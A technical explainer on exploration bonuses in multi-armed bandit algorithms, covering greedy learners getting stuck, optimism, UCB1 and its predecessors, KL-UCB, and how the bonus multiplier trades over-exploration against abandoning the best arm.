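# Optimism in the face of uncertainty: how the size of the exploration bonus decides between exploring too much and getting stuck

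## The choice between exploring and exploiting, and the argument for optimism

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a rule for choosing repeatedly among actions when the learner can discover their rewards only by trying them. The learner rates each action as highly as the evidence so far plausibly allows, then takes the one rated highest. Most algorithms that follow this rule add a bonus to the estimated value of any action that has been tried only a few times, and the designer must choose the bonus's size. If the bonus is too large, the learner keeps returning to actions that are clearly worse, but if it is too small, the learner can drop the best action after a few unlucky results.

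The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which a learner can explore too much or get stuck. A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine, and here a gambler faces a row of them. Each machine, or arm, pays random rewards with a fixed mean that the gambler does not know. In every round the gambler plays one arm and sees what it pays, but not what the others would have paid. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to Thompson's 1933 work on clinical trials, where the arms are treatments and each round brings a new patient, and to Robbins, who formalized it in 1952. Choosing which advertisement to show the next visitor to a web page is also a bandit problem.

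Playing the arm with the best record is exploitation, and playing another arm to learn more about it is exploration. How much exploration is worthwhile depends on how long the game lasts. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996), an early survey of learning from rewards by trial and error, points out that the longer the game, the worse it is to settle on the wrong arm too soon.

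### Two arms and a greedy learner

Suppose there are two arms. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, while arm B gives 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. An arm's gap, written Δ, is the best arm's mean reward minus its own, so B has a gap of 0.1. Regret is the expected reward that a learner loses by not choosing the best arm in every round, so each choice of B adds 0.1 to the regret. With any number of arms, regret is the sum of each arm's gap multiplied by the number of times the learner tried that arm (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

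A gap of 0.1 is hard to detect from a few trials. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds the chance that the average of N trials falls short of the true mean by ε or more. That chance is at most e^(−2Nε²), and the same bound holds for overshooting. Setting the bound to 5 percent gives an ε of 0.39 after 10 trials, 0.12 after 100 and 0.04 after 1,000. The range from the average minus ε to the average plus ε is a confidence interval, a range computed from the data that contains the true mean with a stated high probability. Each arm needs about 600 trials before ε drops to 0.05, half the gap between A and B.

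A greedy learner tries each arm once, then always plays whichever has the higher average. The first two trials have four possible outcomes.

| A's first reward | B's first reward | Probability | What the greedy learner does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | plays A for ever |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | plays B for ever |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | tosses a coin each round until an arm pays, then plays that arm for ever |
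| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | switches between the arms for a while, and may settle on either |

In the second row, A has failed once, so its average is 0, while B has succeeded once, so its average will stay above 0 whatever B does later. The learner therefore never tries A again and never finds out that A was unlucky. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and each round stuck on B loses 0.1 on average, so expected regret is at least about 0.02 per round, or 200 over 10,000 rounds and 2,000 over 100,000. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds is called linear regret, and it means that the learner, on average, never gets better. The true figure is higher because the learner can also get stuck in the third row, where B is the first to succeed in 5 cases out of 11. This raises the total chance of getting stuck on B to at least 0.29.

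The average also doesn't show how uneven the outcomes are. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an example in which the greedy learner misses the best arm with probability at least 0.01 and loses nothing after the opening trials with probability 0.81, so someone who ran it a few times would probably conclude that it works.

More opening trials reduce the risk of getting stuck less than one would think, because A's average only has to fall below what B goes on to deliver. If every opening trial of A had to fail, the risk would be multiplied by 0.4 with each trial and would nearly vanish after ten. But even after 100 trials, A's average has a little under a 2 percent chance of being below 0.5. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Bandit Social Learning*. When the gap between the arms is small compared with 1/√N₀, where N₀ is the number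 of opening trials of each arm, the chance that a greedy learner never plays the better arm again is at least of the order of 1/√N₀. They found no earlier general proof that greedy learning fails, although researchers had taken it for granted for decades.

Their motivating case is a crowd of customers who each read the reviews, buy the product that looks best and leave a review of their own. No customer has a reason to explore for the sake of the others, so the crowd behaves like one greedy learner. Customers who each choose several times explore a little for their own benefit, but Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) show in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* that, with two arms, regret stays linear for any fixed number of choices per person.

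The learner gets trapped because it sees only the reward of the arm it plays. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show this with a starker pair of arms. One always gives a reward of ½, the other gives 1 with probability ¾ and 0 otherwise, and the greedy learner sticks with the first arm forever with probability ¼. If the learner saw both arms' rewards in every round, the same greedy rule would do well, because later rounds would correct an unlucky start.

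Greedy learning can succeed in some settings. When there are very many arms and many are nearly as good as the best, a greedy learner loses little by giving up on one good arm, because it will find another. For arms that share structure, so that trying one gives information about others, *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) traces failure to a "decoy", a false description of the arms that makes the wrong arm look best but correctly predicts that arm's rewards. A greedy learner that adopts a decoy keeps choosing the wrong arm and never sees anything that contradicts the description.

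### Why an optimistic mistake corrects itself

To escape the trap, the learner must sometimes play arms that don't have the best average so far. The usual form of random exploration, ε-greedy, plays a random arm in a small fraction ε of rounds and the arm with the best average in the rest. Thompson sampling draws a model at random from the learner's current beliefs and plays the arm that is best under that model.

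Optimism is a fixed rule for choosing the extra trials. As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe it, the learner works out which environments are consistent with the data, finds the most favourable one, and does what would be best in that environment. For A and B, an environment is a pair of means, and a pair is consistent with the data if each mean lies in its arm's confidence interval. The most favourable pair puts both means at the top of their intervals, so the learner compares these upper ends, called upper confidence bounds (UCBs), and plays the arm with the higher one. Chen and colleagues credit the idea to a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins.

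An optimistic learner plays an arm because, given the rewards seen so far, the arm might be the best. If it is, the learner loses nothing by playing it. Otherwise, the learner loses a little reward but gains evidence about the arm. A poor reward lowers the arm's estimate, and any reward narrows the interval around that estimate. After enough trials, the upper end of the interval falls until another arm looks better.

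The loss from playing the wrong arm is also limited. *From Bandits to Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Munos, 2014) gives the reasoning, which applies to the two arms here as follows. Suppose both intervals contain the true means and the learner plays B. Then B's upper end is at least as high as A's, which is at least 0.6. B's average can exceed its true mean of 0.5 by at most ε, and the upper end is another ε above the average, so the upper end is at most 0.5 + 2ε. For that to reach 0.6, ε for arm B must be at least 0.05. Once ε is smaller than that, the learner has no more reason to play B.

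The argument for optimism assumes that trying an action can refute the optimistic belief that prompted it. This holds in a bandit, because playing an arm produces a reward from that arm, but it can fail in problems with many steps, where an optimistic belief about later steps may survive any number of trials.

Pessimism doesn't correct itself this way. A learner who underrates an arm stops playing it, gets no more data about it and goes on underrating it. Banihashem and colleagues modeled customers who rate a product anywhere from the lower end of its confidence interval up to its average, and found that any degree of pessimism leads to much the same failures as plain greed. But even a small share of optimists helps the others a lot, because the others can read their reviews.

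### Starting values, intervals and bonuses

The simplest way to build optimism into a learner is to start every arm with a high estimated value and then behave greedily. Kaelbling and colleagues introduce the principle this way in their survey, with a learner whose initial beliefs about each action are so favourable that "strong negative evidence is needed to eliminate an action from consideration". They warn that the method still carries "a measurable danger of starving an optimal but unlucky action", though one can make the risk as small as one likes.

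Suppose the learner starts by crediting each of the two arms with five imaginary successes. One early failure then lowers A's estimate to 5/6 instead of 0, and the learner returns to A because B's estimate sinks toward 0.5 as its real record accumulates. The learner can get stuck on B only if A's estimate falls below 0.5, which requires A's failures to outnumber its successes by six at some point. The chance of that ever happening is (0.4/0.6)⁶, or about 9 percent. With twenty imaginary successes, the required excess is 21 failures and the chance drops to about 0.02 percent. But B's estimate then takes longer to sink, so the learner tries B more often. If B succeeds at its true rate, this can take up to about 80 trials, which would yield 8 fewer successes on average than the same number of trials of A.

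How much this helps depends on the arms. If A paid with probability 0.51 instead of 0.6, the same calculation with twenty imaginary successes would allow a risk of up to 43 percent. A head start is fixed, so its effect shrinks as real data accumulate, and the size needed depends on the gap between the arms, which may be unknown.

A second method is to compute a confidence interval from each arm's record and rank the arms by the upper end. Kaelbling published an algorithm of this type, interval estimation, in 1993. It counts each arm's trials and successes and uses them to compute the upper end of a 100(1 − α) percent confidence interval, where the user chooses α. A smaller α gives a wider interval and more exploration. With this method, optimism about an arm shrinks as its record grows, because the interval narrows.

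The third method skips the interval and adds an exploration bonus directly to the average. For a bandit, the usual bonus is

√(ρ ln t / N)

where N is the number of times the learner has tried the arm, t is the number of the current round, ln is the natural logarithm, and ρ is a multiplier that sets the overall size. Because N is under the square root, a learner must try an arm four times as often to halve its bonus. This matches the way the error of an average shrinks. The factor ln t rises with every round, including the rounds in which the learner plays something else, so the bonus of a neglected arm creeps up until the learner goes back to it.

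For some values of ρ, the second and third methods coincide. Substituting the bonus for ε in Hoeffding's inequality shows that, in round t, the chance that the average of N trials plus the bonus lies below the true mean is at most 1/t^(2ρ). UCB1, the best-known algorithm of this family, uses ρ = 2. This gives a bound of 1/t⁴, so the average plus the bonus is the upper end of a very cautious confidence interval. Munos uses ρ = 3/2, which gives 1/t³. With ρ = 0.1 the bound is 1/t^0.2, which still allows a 16 percent chance of error in round 10,000. Programmers can still use such a bonus, and many do use small ones, but it no longer comes with a useful guarantee.

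The growth of ln t matters, even though it is slow. Banihashem and colleagues studied learners that replace ln t with a constant η, so the bonus is √(η/N). Such a learner can still abandon the best arm permanently. The probability of this falls exponentially as η grows but never reaches zero, so regret remains linear in the number of rounds. The problem goes away only if η grows like the logarithm of that number.

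### Too much optimism and too little

After the same unlucky start, in which A fails and B succeeds, a learner with ρ = 2 gives both arms a bonus of 1.48 in round 3. It plays B, which has the better average. B's bonus then shrinks with each trial while A's grows, so the learner returns to A in round 7 even if B succeeds every time.

With ρ = 0.1, the learner takes longer to return to A, and each further failure multiplies the wait. If B's average is about 0.5, the learner returns only when A's average plus its bonus exceeds that. After one failure, this happens in round 13 at the earliest. A starts with three failures in about one run in sixteen, and the learner then stays away until about round 1,800. Five failures in a row, which happen at the start of one run in a hundred, keep it away until about round 270,000. Getting stuck means abandoning the best action after unlucky early results,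 either forever, as the greedy learner does, or for so long that the effect is practically the same.

The opposite fault is over-exploration, which means continuing to try actions that the evidence already shows to be inferior. For a rough calculation, suppose that both averages have settled at their true values, 0.6 and 0.5. The learner then divides its trials so that average plus bonus stays about equal for the two arms. With ρ = 2, it will have played B about 880 times by round 10,000, for a regret of 88. By then the standard error of B's average is under 0.02, so the gap of 0.1 is more than five standard errors wide and there is little doubt which arm is better. With ρ = 8, it will have played B about 1,930 times, for a regret of 193, which is close to the minimum of 200 that the greedy learner loses by getting stuck.

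Between round 10,000 and round 100,000, the greedy learner's regret rises from 200 to 2,000. The regret of the learner with ρ = 2 rises only from 88 to about 173, because it grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

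## UCB1 and its predecessors: how the bonus got its form

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that the best regret a reliable learner can achieve is logarithmic in the number of rounds, T, and worked out the smallest possible multiple of ln T. They also introduced the first upper confidence bounds for bandits. UCB1, from 2002, is simpler and applies to more kinds of reward, but its bonus is larger than it needs to be.

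### The least a learner must lose

No lower limit on regret can hold for every learner on every pair of arms, because a learner that always plays A loses nothing when A happens to be the better arm. Lai and Robbins therefore considered only rules whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T, whichever arms they face. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, call such rules consistent. In the long run, the regret of a consistent rule is at least ln T times the sum, over all inferior arms, of

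Δ / KL(inferior arm, best arm).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly rewards from one arm reveal that they don't come from the other. For arms that pay 1 with probability p or q and otherwise 0, it is

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Each trial of an inferior arm adds Δ to the regret, so the result means that a consistent rule must try each inferior arm at least about ln T / KL times.

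The logarithm comes from comparing two worlds. Suppose the learner plays B only n times in T rounds. In a second world, B gives a reward with probability slightly above 0.6, which makes it the best arm. The same n rewards from B would be less likely there by a factor of roughly e^(−n·KL), but if they occurred, the learner would again play B only n times. It would then lose reward in proportion to T, so the expected loss is proportional to T·e^(−n·KL). For this loss to grow more slowly than every positive power of T, n must be at least about ln T / KL. A rule that typically plays B less often than that must do badly on some other pair of arms.

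For B and A, KL(0.5, 0.6) is 0.0204. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so over 10,000 rounds the formula gives about 450 trials of B and a regret of 45.

### From leaders and challengers to an index

Lai and Robbins also constructed a rule that reaches this limit. In each round, the leader is the arm with the highest average among those the learner has played in at least a fixed share of the rounds. The arms take turns as challenger. If the challenger's upper confidence bound is at least as high as the leader's plain average, the learner plays the challenger. Otherwise, it plays the leader.

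The upper bound has to meet two conditions, and they correspond to the two ways in which a bonus can have the wrong size. The chance that an arm's bound ever drops by some fixed amount below the arm's true mean must shrink faster than 1/T, because otherwise the learner would abandon good arms too often. And an inferior arm's bound may stay above the best mean for only about ln T / KL trials, because otherwise the learner would explore too much. For normally distributed rewards with a known standard deviation σ, a bonus of about

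σ√(2 ln t / N)

meets both conditions. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most ½. With σ = ½, this is the bonus √(ρ ln t / N) with ρ = ½, a quarter of the multiplier that UCB1 later used.

For other kinds of reward, the bound can be harder to compute. Lai and Robbins used medians instead of averages for double-exponential rewards, which fall far from their centre more often than normal ones do, so the learner has to store every reward from each arm.

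Two years later, Lai dropped the leader and the turns. In *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Lai, 1987), the learner computes an index for each arm from that arm's own record and plays the arm with the highest index. Ren and Zhang identify this as the first index rule built on upper confidence bounds. The learner must know T in advance, and for normal rewards a version of the bonus is σ√(2 ln(T/N) / N). Dividing T by N reduces the bonus of an arm that has been played often. In a game of 10,000 rounds, an arm with 1,000 trials gets half the bonus it would get if the formula used ln T instead of ln(T/N). Lai proved that rules of this type are optimal as T grows, both for each fixed set of arms and on average over a prior distribution of arms, and found in simulations that they also do well when T is moderate. Ren and Zhang complain that later machine-learning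 papers that developed similar indices did not cite this work early on.

In 1995 two papers removed the need to know T. In *Sample mean based index policies by O(log n) regret*, Agrawal (1995) built indices that use an arm's rewards only through their average, and proved that the regret is logarithmic. For one-parameter exponential families, which include 0-or-1 rewards and normal rewards with known variance, the factor in front of the logarithm is also the best possible. In the other paper, Katehakis and Robbins studied normal rewards with known variance. *Normal Bandits of Unknown Means and Variances* (Cowan, Honda and Katehakis, 2015) gives the Katehakis–Robbins index as the average plus σ√(2 ln t / N) and describes it as optimal. So by 1995 statisticians had a simple bonus that grew with t and shrank with N at the right rates and, for normal rewards with known variance, was the right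 size.

### Interval estimation: the same choice without a proof

Kaelbling arrived at nearly the same rule from the practical side with interval estimation, in which the user sets the confidence level by choosing α. In their 1996 survey, Kaelbling and colleagues list the method among "ad hoc" techniques, which lack a formal justification, but report that it works very well in experiments. For rewards of 0 or 1, they recommend a normal approximation to the interval, and the exact binomial distribution when an arm has been tried only a few times.

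The simplest normal approximation estimates the spread of the rewards from the same few trials it uses to estimate their mean. If an arm has failed on its only trial, the estimated spread is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0 and the learner has no reason to try the arm again. An exact 95 percent binomial interval would still extend to 0.975.

A constant α is a bigger problem in the long run. When an arm's average is near one half, the upper end of a 95 percent interval lies about 0.98/√N above it, regardless of the round. This equals a bonus with ρ = ½ in round 7, 0.14 in round 1,000, and 0.10 in round 10,000. For a given N, the interval doesn't widen as the chances to be misled accumulate, so the learner can permanently stop playing the best arm, as it can with any bonus that lacks the ln t.

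The method does not require α to be constant. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a general form in which the confidence level may change from round to round and each implementation must specify the values. They add that the early extensions to problems with many steps also had extensive experimental support but no formal results.

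### The UCB1 bonus and its proof

UCB1 fills in the confidence level. The learner plays each arm once, and after that it always plays the arm with the highest value of

average + √(2 ln t / N).

In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) derived UCB1 from Agrawal's index. UCB1 is also interval estimation with a confidence level that rises every round, although the paper cites nothing by Kaelbling. They proved a regret bound that holds after any number of rounds, whereas earlier results described only the limit as T grows. The bound applies to any rewards between 0 and 1, so the learner doesn't need to know their family of distributions.

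The bonus follows from Hoeffding's inequality. Setting the inequality's bound, e^(−2Nε²), equal to t^(−4) gives 2Nε² = 4 ln t, so the bonus is ε = √(2 ln t / N), with a multiplier of ρ = 2.

The proof explains the choice of the fourth power. Since regret is Δ times the number of trials of the inferior arm, it is enough to bound the number of times the learner plays B. Suppose the learner plays B in round t, after the opening trials. Then B's average plus its bonus is at least as high as A's, and at least one of these statements must be true:

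- A's average is below A's true mean by at least A's bonus.
- B's average is above B's true mean by at least B's bonus.
- B's bonus is more than half the gap.

If all three were false, A's upper end would be above 0.6 and B's below it, so the learner would play A.

B's bonus exceeds half the gap only while B has been played few times. Solving 2√(2 ln t / N) > Δ for N gives N < 8 ln t / Δ², so over the whole game B is played at most about 8 ln T / Δ² times while its bonus is that large.

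Any further plays of B require a misleading average. For a given number of trials, each arm's average is misleading with probability at most t^(−4). But the number of trials each arm has had by round t depends on earlier rewards, so Auer and colleagues add up the probabilities over all possible pairs of trial counts for the two arms. There are fewer than t² such pairs and two ways to be misled, which gives at most 2t² · t^(−4) = 2/t² for round t. The sum of 2/t² over all rounds is π²/3, or about 3.3, so the total stays below this however long the game lasts. A smaller power than the fourth would give a larger bound after the multiplication by t².

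Adding the two parts, and 1 for rounding up, gives an expected number of plays of B of at most

8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

Multiplying this by Δ gives a regret of at most 8 ln T / Δ plus a constant, (1 + π²/3)Δ. With more than two arms, each inferior arm adds its own terms of this form.

With a general multiplier ρ, the same steps give 4ρ ln T / Δ² for the plays due to an oversized bonus. This part grows in proportion to ρ because a larger bonus takes longer to shrink to half the gap. The part due to misleading averages becomes the sum of 2t^(2−2ρ), which stays finite as T grows only if ρ is greater than 3/2. At ρ = 1 every round adds 2 to the sum, so the bound does not rule out the learner playing B for the whole game.

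This failure is partly due to how the proof counts. The statement about A's average involves only A's trials, and the one about B's average involves only B's, so the proof can sum over each arm's counts separately instead of over pairs. That sum is 2t^(1−2ρ), and its total over all t is finite for any ρ above 1. Munos uses a multiplier of 3/2, which keeps the constant π²/3 and lowers the 8 to 6. Ren and Zhang credit Bubeck with a 2010 proof that works for any ρ above ½. The algorithm may still work with a multiplier that no proof covers.

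### What the bound allows and what the learner does

For the arms that pay with probability 0.6 and 0.5, the bound can be compared with other figures for the same 10,000 rounds.

| | Trials of B | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| UCB1's guarantee | at most about 7,400 | 737 |
| A coin toss in every round | 5,000 | 500 |
| Rough calculation for UCB1 with averages at their true values | 880 | 88 |
| Leading term of the Lai–Robbins bound | 450 | 45 |

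Until about round 7,100, the guaranteed limit on trials of B is higher than the number of rounds played, and until about round 15,400 the guarantee is worse than the regret expected from choosing by coin toss. After that its advantage grows without limit, because the regret from coin tossing grows linearly and the bound grows logarithmically.

The figure of 7,400 is an upper bound on the expected number of trials of B, not a forecast, and it has to hold for every pair of reward distributions between 0 and 1 with a gap of 0.1. Two conservative steps in the proof account for most of the difference between 7,400 and 880. First, the proof allows B's average to exceed its true mean by a full bonus, so the learner is sure to stop trying B only once B's bonus has shrunk to half the gap. In a typical run B's average is close to 0.5, and the bonus only has to shrink to the gap itself, which takes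 a quarter as many trials, about 1,840. Second, the proof ignores A's bonus. After some 9,000 trials of A, that bonus is still 0.045, which puts A's upper end near 0.645, so B drops behind after only about 880 trials of its own.

The figure of 450 isn't a forecast either, or even a strict minimum for a game of this length. The Lai–Robbins theorem describes the limit as T grows, and in a game of 10,000 rounds the smaller terms still matter. Ren and Zhang give an example for normal rewards and a known T. They choose the size of the bonus to minimise most of their regret bound, and the result is a bound proportional to

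2 ln T − 3 ln ln T − ln π + 1,

apart from a remainder that vanishes as T grows. With σ = ½ and a gap of 0.1, the leading term 2 ln T alone corresponds to 460 trials of the inferior arm in 10,000 rounds. The whole expression corresponds to about 290.

The factor of 8 in UCB1's guarantee leaves a lot of room for improvement. Auer and colleagues note that KL is never smaller than 2Δ², so the Lai–Robbins count is at most ln T / (2Δ²), a sixteenth of UCB1's leading term. Ren and Zhang give ½ as the best possible factor for this kind of index when rewards are known only to lie between 0 and 1.

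### KL-UCB: an interval that fits the rewards

Hoeffding's inequality treats every arm as if its rewards varied as much as rewards between 0 and 1 can. An arm that pays 1 in half of its trials does vary that much, but an arm that almost never pays varies far less, and a short record already rules out a high mean. KL-UCB, an index that Garivier and Cappé named in 2011, takes this into account. For rewards of 0 or 1, an arm's upper end is the largest q, no lower than the arm's average, for which

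N · KL(average, q) ≤ ln t + 3 ln ln t.

The left-hand side measures how implausible the arm's record would be if its true mean were q. The learner keeps raising q until the record becomes too implausible, and the permitted implausibility grows slowly with t. For an arm with 100 trials in round 10,000, the two algorithms give these upper ends:

| Average after 100 trials | UCB1 | KL-UCB |
|---|---|---|
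| 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 0.98 | 1.41 | just under 1 |

UCB1 adds 0.43 in every row, even where the total exceeds 1, the highest mean an arm can have. KL-UCB adds 0.26 in the middle row and 0.19 in the top row, and its upper bound never exceeds 1.

This form of interval also leads to the Lai–Robbins count. Once B's average has settled near 0.5, its upper end falls below 0.6 when N · KL(0.5, 0.6) exceeds ln t + 3 ln ln t. The learner therefore needs about (ln T + 3 ln ln T) / KL trials of B. As T grows, ln ln T becomes negligible beside ln T, but this can take a long time. In round 10,000, 3 ln ln T is 6.7 and ln T is 9.2, so the count is about 780 instead of the 450 that ln T alone would give. As Ren and Zhang report, Cappé and colleagues proved in 2013 a regret bound that holds for finite T and has the Lai–Robbins factor in front of ln T, for all one-parameter exponential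 families. A variant called KL-UCB+ replaces ln t + 3 ln ln t with ln(t/N), which brings back Lai's 1987 idea of giving a smaller bonus to an arm with a longer record.

How much the new shape helps depends on the arms. It hardly helps for A and B, where KL is 0.0204 and 2Δ² is 0.0200. Any large improvement over UCB1 there comes from a narrower interval, which a smaller ρ would also give. The shape helps much more with two advertisements that visitors click with probability 0.02 and 0.01, shown to a million visitors. The Lai–Robbins term for the worse one is about 4,400 showings. An index with the Hoeffding shape and the best factor, ½, would need about 69,000, and the leading term of UCB1's guarantee is 1.1 million, more than the number of visitors.

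Normal rewards with an unknown spread need another form. An arm's first few rewards may lie close together by accident, and a bonus based on their spread would then be much too small. Auer and colleagues proposed UCB1-Normal, which has 16 in place of the 2 under the square root and the measured standard deviation S in front. Their proof rests on two inequalities that they could check only numerically. In 1996, Burnetas and Katehakis had suggested S√(t^(2/N) − 1), which is almost the same as S√(2 ln t / N) when N is large but much bigger when N is small. They could not prove it optimal. Cowan and colleagues showed that the inequality Burnetas and Katehakis had hoped to use is false, then proved optimality for the same bonus with N − 2 in place of N. This barely changes the bonus for an arm with many trials, but after three trials it raises the bonus from about S·t^(1/3) to about S·t.

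### The experiments of 2002

Auer and colleagues also ran simulations, mostly to compare variants of UCB1 with a tuned form of random exploration. They used seven sets of arms with rewards of 0 or 1. Three sets had two arms and four had ten. The easiest pair had mean rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, and the hardest had 0.55 and 0.45. Each run lasted 100,000 rounds, and they averaged the results over 100 runs.

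The random rule, εn-greedy, explores less over time. With K arms, it plays a random arm in round t with probability cK/(d²t), or in every round while that number exceeds 1. Here c is a constant and d is a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the second best. Exploring at a constant rate would give linear regret, but Auer and colleagues proved that with this schedule and a large enough c, the chance of playing an inferior arm falls like 1/t. Even so, with arms A and B, c = 5 and d = 0.1, the learner plays at random for the first 1,000 rounds, and random choices alone lead to about 1,650 trials of B by round 10,000.

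The index rules in the comparison were UCB2 and UCB1-Tuned. UCB2 plays the chosen arm for a whole block of rounds, and the blocks grow longer each time the learner returns to that arm. This brings the provable number of trials as close as one likes to ln T / (2Δ²), although the constant added to it then grows without limit. UCB1-Tuned replaces UCB1's bonus with

√((ln t / N) · min(¼, V)),

where V is the measured variance of the arm's rewards plus √(2 ln t / N), an allowance for error in that measurement.

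Before the main comparison, Auer and colleagues tried different parameter settings on the arms with means 0.9 and 0.8. Regret always grew linearly when a parameter was too small, and logarithmically but with a large factor when it was too large. UCB2 was fairly insensitive to its setting as long as it was small, so they used one value in all the other experiments. They found no value of c that worked reasonably well for εn-greedy on every set of arms.

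With the best c for each set, εn-greedy nearly always came first. The main exceptions were two of the sets with ten arms, where random exploration tries the worst arms as often as the promising ones. With a poor c, its results quickly got worse on all but one set. The comparison also favoured εn-greedy because Auer and colleagues set d to the true gap, which a real learner would not know. UCB1-Tuned did about as well as a well-tuned εn-greedy in most cases, without tuning or knowledge of the gap. UCB2 was always slightly worse than UCB1-Tuned.

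The only experimental result that "Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem" reports for UCB1 itself is that UCB1-Tuned did substantially better in essentially all the experiments. This is probably mostly because UCB1-Tuned has a smaller bonus. Its formula caps the multiplier at ¼, an eighth of UCB1's. When the means are near one half, the measured variance is near its maximum and the multiplier stays at about ¼, so for A and B the tuned rule behaves like UCB1 with a much smaller ρ.

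Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for UCB1-Tuned, and the Lai–Robbins theorem suggests why. With ρ = ¼ and means near one half, a learner in a long game typically plays the inferior arm only about ln T / (4Δ²) times, half of what the theorem requires of a consistent rule.

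## UCB1 with a larger or smaller multiplier

UCB1-Tuned did well in 2002 with a bonus too small for any proof to cover. Lowering UCB1's own multiplier, ρ, is similarly appealing because a smaller bonus wastes fewer trials on inferior arms. In the long run, regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds if ρ is at or above a critical value, but like a power of that number if ρ is lower. In games of realistic length, however, the best multiplier is often well below the critical value.

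### The critical value

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, worked out what happens on both sides of the limit. They took two arms whose rewards are normally distributed (Gaussian) with variance σ², and a learner with the bonus √(ρ ln t / N). As the number of rounds T grows, expected regret grows

- like T^(1 − ρ/2σ²) if ρ is below 2σ²
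- like (ρ/Δ) ln T if ρ is 2σ² or more.

At a quarter of the critical value, regret grows like T^0.75, so making the game ten times as long multiplies regret by about 5.6. At half the critical value, the factor is about 3.2. At the critical value or above, going from 10,000 rounds to 100,000 increases regret by only about a quarter. The same theorem covers Thompson sampling, with the algorithm's assumed reward variance in place of ρ/2.

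The power of T comes from runs in which the better arm starts badly. Suppose its first reward is so low that the arm looks worse than the other for the rest of the game, even with the bonus. The bonus of an arm with one trial reaches √(ρ ln T) by the end, so the first reward must be at least that far below the other arm's mean. For Gaussian rewards, the chance of this is about e^(−ρ ln T / 2σ²), which equals T^(−ρ/2σ²), apart from factors that change more slowly than any power of T. Such a run loses about ΔT, and multiplying this loss by the chance gives the exponent in the theorem. The gap Δ drops out of the exponent because it is small compared with √(ρ ln T) in a long enough game.

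Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most ½, so 2σ² is at most ½. Earlier work had found the same critical value, ½, for such rewards. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári (2009) studied UCB1 with a variable multiplier in *Exploration-exploitation tradeoff using variance estimates in multi-armed bandits*. Salomon and Audibert (2011), in *Robustness of anytime bandit policies*, credit them with showing that logarithmic regret is no longer guaranteed below ½. Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011), in *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies*, then found that below ½, regret for the worst choice of arms grows roughly like T^(1 − 2ρ), which is the Gaussian formula with σ = ½.

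Hoeffding's inequality leads to the same exponent. It bounds the chance that the upper end of an arm's confidence interval is too low in round t by t^(−2ρ). Summed over T rounds, this bound is about ln T when ρ is ½, and about T^(1 − 2ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) when ρ is smaller. Salomon and colleagues showed that regret can be this large, using a best arm that gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and an inferior arm that always gives slightly less than ½. The exponent gets closer to 1 − 2ρ as the gap between the arms' mean rewards shrinks.

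### Waiting for the better arm

The two sides of the critical value also differ in how quickly the cost of an error rises. Suppose arm A, with its mean of 0.6, fails on its first trial, and arm B's average settles near its mean of 0.5. The learner can't return to A until A's bonus, √(ρ ln t), reaches 0.5, which happens at about round

e^(0.25/ρ).

With ρ = 0.05, the return comes at round 148. With ρ = 0.02, it comes at about round 268,000, so in a game of 10,000 rounds the learner is hardly better than a greedy one. This calculation leaves out B's own bonus, which delays the return a little more.

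Reducing ρ from 0.05 to 0.02 therefore makes the wait about 1,800 times as long. Increasing ρ has a much milder effect, because the regret from over-exploration, (ρ/Δ) ln T, is only proportional to ρ. Raising ρ from 2 to 5 multiplies that regret by 2.5. In games of moderate length the increase is even smaller, since A's bonus grows along with B's. Over 10,000 rounds, the rough calculation that gave a regret of 88 for ρ = 2 gives 31 for ρ = 0.5, so quadrupling ρ less than triples the regret.

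The waiting times also show where the power of T comes from for these two arms. If A starts with n failures in a row, its bonus is √(ρ ln t / n) and the learner doesn't try it again until about round e^(0.25n/ρ). For the learner to stay away for a whole game of T rounds, A must start with about 4ρ ln T failures in a row. The chance of that is 0.4 raised to the power 4ρ ln T, or T^(−3.67ρ). Each such game loses about 0.1T, so these games add roughly 0.1 · T^(1 − 3.67ρ) to the expected regret. A can also fall far enough behind with occasional successes, and allowing for the most likely mixture of failures and successes changes 3.67 to about 3.43.

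For A and B, regret therefore becomes logarithmic once ρ exceeds about 0.29, well below ½. A single reward from a Gaussian arm can be low enough to outweigh any bonus, but A's rewards can't fall below 0, so it takes a series of failures to outweigh A's bonus. A learner needs the value ½ if it must handle any pair of arms with rewards between 0 and 1.

Exploring too much does little harm only if the game is long enough for the bonus to shrink to the size of the gap. Until then, a learner with a very large bonus keeps switching between the arms and does about as badly as one that tosses a coin. For A and B, its regret can reach 500 in 10,000 rounds. A run stuck on B from the start has twice that regret, but only some runs get stuck. In a short game, a multiplier that is much too large can therefore cause as much regret on average as one that is much too small.

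### The asymmetry in simulations

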